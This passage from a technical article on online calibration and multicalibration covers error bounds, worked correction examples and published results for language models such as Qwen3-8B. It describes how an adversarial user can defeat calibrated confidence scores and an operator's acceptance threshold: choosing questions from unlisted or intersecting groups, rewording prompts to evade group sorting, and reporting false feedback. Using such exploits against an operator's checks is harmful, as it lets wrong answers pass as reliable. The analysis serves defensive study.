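A longer list also makes each record more subject to luck, because the program uses each score less often. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the balance by first assuming that the program is given the probability that the next answer will be right. The program rounds this probability to the nearest of $m$ scores, which adds an error of at most $T/m$ over $T$ rounds. If it uses each score about $T/m$ times, luck shifts the number of right answers at each score by roughly $\sqrt{T/m}$, which adds up to $\sqrt{mT}$ over all the scores. With $m\approx T^{1/3}$, both errors are about $T^{2/3}$. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then implies that some randomised program does equally well without being given the probabilities.

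For a million answers, this means about 100 different scores and a cumulative error of around 10,000, or 0.01 per answer, ignoring constant factors. The error per answer shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

The exponent 2/3 was the best known for over two decades. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that a program can do better, but did not specify by how much. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (October 2026).

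| Result | Exponent of $T$ | Value for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A program can keep the error to this order (1998) | 0.6667 | 10,000 |
| A program can keep the error to this order (October 2026) | 0.6629 | 9,500 |
| An opponent can force an error of this order (2024) | 0.5439 | 1,800 |

The improvement relies on deliberately inaccurate scores. Suppose answers with score 0.6 have been right more than 60% of the time, and the next answer has a 50% chance of being right. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5 is too high for this answer, but on average it cancels 0.1 of the old error. To work out when such cancellations are possible, Dagan and colleagues studied a simpler game in which two players place and erase plus and minus signs in a row of cells.

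The gain for an operator is negligible, about 5% over a million rounds. Both proofs also use the minimax theorem, which doesn't supply a practical program. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a program whose running time grows slightly faster than $T^{3.5}$. For a million rounds, that is more than $10^{21}$ steps, so the older methods are still more practical.

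Dagan and colleagues proved that the opponent in the last row of the table can force an error of that order even with a sequence of results chosen without looking at the scores.

### Keeping the draw secret

The guarantee holds even if the user knows the program, its whole history and the probability that it will draw each score. It fails if the user can see the drawn score before committing to a question, because the strategy that defeats a fixed rule then works again. A service would allow this if it showed people a score, let them withdraw the question and recorded only the questions they kept.

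Gupta and Ramdas avoid the need for secrecy by letting the program report a narrow range, such as 0.45 to 0.55. Once the result is known, they judge the program by whichever end of the range is closer to it. With ranges no wider than 0.1, a program without randomness can keep the ECE below $0.05+10/T$ after $T$ rounds, or 0.06 after 1,000 rounds. But an operator with an acceptance threshold of 0.5 has to accept or reject the answer before knowing which end of the range will count.

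*Smooth calibration* is a more lenient measure of error that treats nearly equal scores almost alike. Programs without randomness can achieve low error by this measure, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best possible cumulative error over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. However, a program that alternates between scores of 0.499 and 0.501 would look well calibrated even if a user made every answer at 0.499 right and every answer at 0.501 wrong. An operator who accepts only answers scored above 0.5 would then accept only wrong ones.

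### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster's method achieves calibration using only its past confidence scores and results, without using the question or the answer. Calibration in this game is therefore no evidence that a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always announces 50% is as well calibrated as one who correctly announces 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

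A harder test wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Drucker, 2011) describes a result by Sandroni. If a test finishes in finite time, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it with, say, 95% probability whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with the same probability. Fortnow and Vohra later gave evidence that the strategy for passing can take impractically long to compute, even when the test itself runs quickly.

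The guarantee limits how many more errors reach an operator than the scores imply. Suppose the program gives a score of 0.9 to 100,000 of a million answers. The scores imply that about 10,000 of those are wrong, and a cumulative error of 10,000 allows at most 20,000. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that any answer gets a high score. A user who makes the model right half the time, in an unpredictable order, can push a calibrated program towards 0.5 for every answer. A threshold of 0.8 would then reject them all, an effect similar to forced deferral in a cascade.

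### Multicalibration

Multicalibration does use the content of the question. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018, originally to make predictions fair to different groups of people. An operator lists some groups of questions, which may overlap, such as "asks for a citation" and "is about medicine". The score $f$ is multicalibrated if, for every listed group $g$ and every score $p$ that occurs in it,

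$$P\big(Y=1\mid f(X)=p,\ X\in g\big)=p$$

In practice, the gaps only have to be small. Detommaso and colleagues measure a group's error by the average squared gap between score and accuracy within it. They require this error to be less than $\alpha/P(g)$, where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the questions, so the requirement is looser for smaller groups. With $\alpha=0.01$, a group with 10% of the questions can have a typical gap of up to 32 percentage points. For a group with 1% of the questions, the limit is 1, which no gap can exceed, so the requirement has no effect.

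The basic procedure starts from any existing score and a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

1. Round every score to a grid.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, calculate the gap between the score and the accuracy. Multiply the squared gap by the combination's share of all answers.
3. Take the combination with the largest product and change its score to its actual accuracy.
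4. Round again, and repeat until every group meets the requirement.

Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score by the product in step 2. The score can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ corrections.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.80, and 800 of them are right. The groups are citations, medicine and all questions, and $\alpha=0.001$.

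| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Score at start | After 1st correction | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical citations | 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Other citations | 300 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Other medical questions | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everything else | 400 | 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Citations make up 40% of the answers, and their accuracy of 0.65 is 0.15 below the score, so the product of their share and squared gap is $0.4\times0.15^2=0.009$. For medical questions, which have an accuracy of 0.73, the product is 0.001. The first correction therefore lowers the score for all citations to 0.65.

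That leaves 600 answers at 0.80, of which 90% are right, so the second correction raises them to 0.90. Medical citations belong to both groups, and correcting citations as a whole left them with a score of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50. The third correction therefore lowers the medical answers at 0.65 to 0.50. The remaining gaps are 5 points or less, so the procedure stops.

An operator with a threshold of 0.75 would have accepted all 1,000 answers at the start, with 20% wrong. After the corrections, the operator accepts 600, with 10% wrong.

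### Results for language models

Questions don't come with group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering questions with similar meanings and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics. The basic procedure tended to fit chance patterns in small groups. Their improved version corrects larger sets of answers at once and stops when the Brier score no longer improves on separate data, so it may stop before every group meets the formal requirement.

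They tested four open models. The table shows the average squared gap for some of the 16 topics in MMLU, averaged over the models. "One curve" means a single rescaling of all the scores, without groups.

| Topic | Before | One curve | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
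| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Average of all 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

The typical gap (the square root of the average) fell from 30 points to 15, but most of the improvement came from the single curve. The raw scores were probably off in the same direction on most topics. The basic multicalibration procedure averaged 0.041, which was worse than the single curve.

Groups mattered much more for biographies. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people, split the texts into separate claims and checked each claim automatically. They formed 77 overlapping groups from single attributes, such as sex, and from pairs of attributes. These are the squared gaps for Llama when the score was agreement among repeated samples.

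| Correction | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3229 | 0.4234 |
| One curve | 0.0002 | 0.0579 |
| One curve plus an adjustment for each group | 0.0002 | 0.0063 |

After the single curve, the typical gap was only 1.5 points overall but 24 points in the worst group. The group adjustments reduced the worst-group gap to 8 points. This method corrects each group's average score, which is slightly weaker than full multicalibration. Chance makes the worst of 77 groups look somewhat worse than it is, but that applies to every row.

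Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on four sets of questions. Besides topics, they used ten groups based on features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected itself. The table shows the squared gap in the worst topic.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
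|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.534 | 0.328 | 0.748 |
| One for all answers | 0.061 | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.436 |
| By topic | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.090 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

Correcting by topic greatly reduced the worst error, most of all on PopQA, but the typical gap in the worst topic was still 18 to 30 points. Adding the reasoning groups didn't consistently reduce this gap, though it lowered the overall Brier score by 4.5% to 15%.

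Grouping answers by the model's reasoning also revealed calibration errors that cancelled out within a topic. After correction by topic, one group of answers about computer security had scores between 70% and 80%. The scores averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers, even though the average scores were almost the same. A user who could predict which security questions lead the model to treat several answers as plausible would therefore find wrong answers about twice as often as the scores imply.

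### When the chooser changes the questions

Multicalibration protects against someone who only changes how often each group comes up. If the scores are accurate within citations and within medicine, they are also accurate for a user who asks random questions from either group or any mixture of the two. Multicalibration would remove the opponent's advantage in the example of state capitals and citations.

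This works only if the questions within each group resemble those in the operator's data. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't hold for prompts an adversary generates. Fedorova and colleagues measured the effect of changing the questions by correcting the scores on one benchmark and testing them on another. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions.

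| Brier score | No correction | By topic | By topic and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected on MMLU, tested on PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.259 |
| Corrected on PopQA, tested on MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.269 |
| Corrected and tested on PopQA | 0.382 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Corrections by topic made the scores worse than the raw ones in both transfers, and in three of the twelve transfers overall. The transfer from MMLU to PopQA is the dangerous one, since corrections learned on questions the model usually gets right tend to leave it overconfident on questions it usually gets wrong. The reasoning groups transferred better, perhaps because signs of hesitation mean much the same thing on any topic.

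*Online multicalibration* combines multicalibration with the forecasting game to deal with an opponent who keeps changing the questions. The opponent picks both the question and the result in each round, and the program must keep its cumulative error small within every group. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, known programs keep this error to about $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|G|}$ over $T$ rounds for $|G|$ groups, apart from smaller factors. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 therefore raises the limit by only 41%.

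The paper also proves that the exponent can't be lower than 2/3 in general. In the proof, the opponent tells the program the true chance of a right answer in every round. The rounds fall into three groups, depending on whether the program's score is well above that chance, well below it, or close to it. Deliberately inaccurate scores now add to the program's error in the first two groups, so it can't use them to cancel old errors. If it reports honest scores, random variation builds up in the third group.

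The number of groups thus matters little, but small groups are a serious problem. Over a million rounds, the limit on cumulative error is at least of order 10,000. A group with 10,000 questions could have a gap of 100 percentage points without exceeding that limit, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a user who asks 1% of the questions, even if the operator makes that user a separate group.

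### The feedback an operator actually gets

Both the original game and online multicalibration require the program to learn after every round whether the answer was right. Some operators can find out, for instance by testing whether code works. But most chatbot users never report whether an answer was right, and an operator who already knew all the right answers wouldn't need the model.

An operator could instead check a random sample. If it checks 1% of a million answers, and users can't tell which ones, the guarantee is roughly that of a game with 10,000 rounds. The error per answer is then of order 0.05 rather than 0.01.

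The feedback must also be honest. If the operator relies on users to report errors, an exploiter can report wrong answers as right, which teaches the program to give them high scores. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a more capable language model could judge the answers when human labels are missing, but they advise caution. A judge that shares the model's errors would confirm them, and models do share errors when a definition is missing.

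### Patterns outside the named groups

Even with perfect data, multicalibration gives no guarantee for a group that the operator hasn't listed. After the corrections in the worked example, 400 answers outside both named groups have a score of 0.90, and 30 of them are wrong. Suppose 50 of these 400 questions are crossword clues, and the model gets 25 of those wrong. Someone who asks only crossword clues then sees a 50% error rate instead of the 10% that the score implies, even though every listed group still meets the requirement.

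A chooser may also find a gap by combining groups the operator listed. Suppose every answer has a score of 0.70, and two overlapping groups, A and B, divide the answers into four equal parts.

| | In B | Not in B |
|---|---|---|
| In A | 60% right | 80% right |
| Not in A | 80% right | 60% right |

The model's answers are 70% right in group A, in group B and across the whole set, so its scores are perfectly multicalibrated for these groups. But a user who asks only questions that belong to both groups gets 40% errors instead of 30%. The operator could list every combination of attributes, but 20 yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, and most would contain too few marked answers to measure accuracy.

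The program has to recognise which groups a question belongs to before it can apply the right correction to the score. If a language model does the sorting, a user might also evade that correction by wording a citation request as part of a story, so that the program applies the correction for fiction instead.

An operator can respond by searching for overconfident regions, as in the algorithms described earlier, and adding each one as a new group. This removes the large patterns fairly quickly, because correcting a pattern with a share $s$ of the questions and a gap $d$ lowers the Brier score by $sd^2$, and the score cannot go below zero. Qwen3-8B's Brier score on MMLU was 0.112 after correction by topic and reasoning, so at most 124 further corrections could each remove a 30-point gap covering 1% of the questions. For patterns that cover one question in 10,000, the limit rises to about 12,400,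 and the operator would need marked examples of each. A chooser needs to find only one uncorrected pattern, and until the operator corrects it, the limit on the error rate is again the selection bound.
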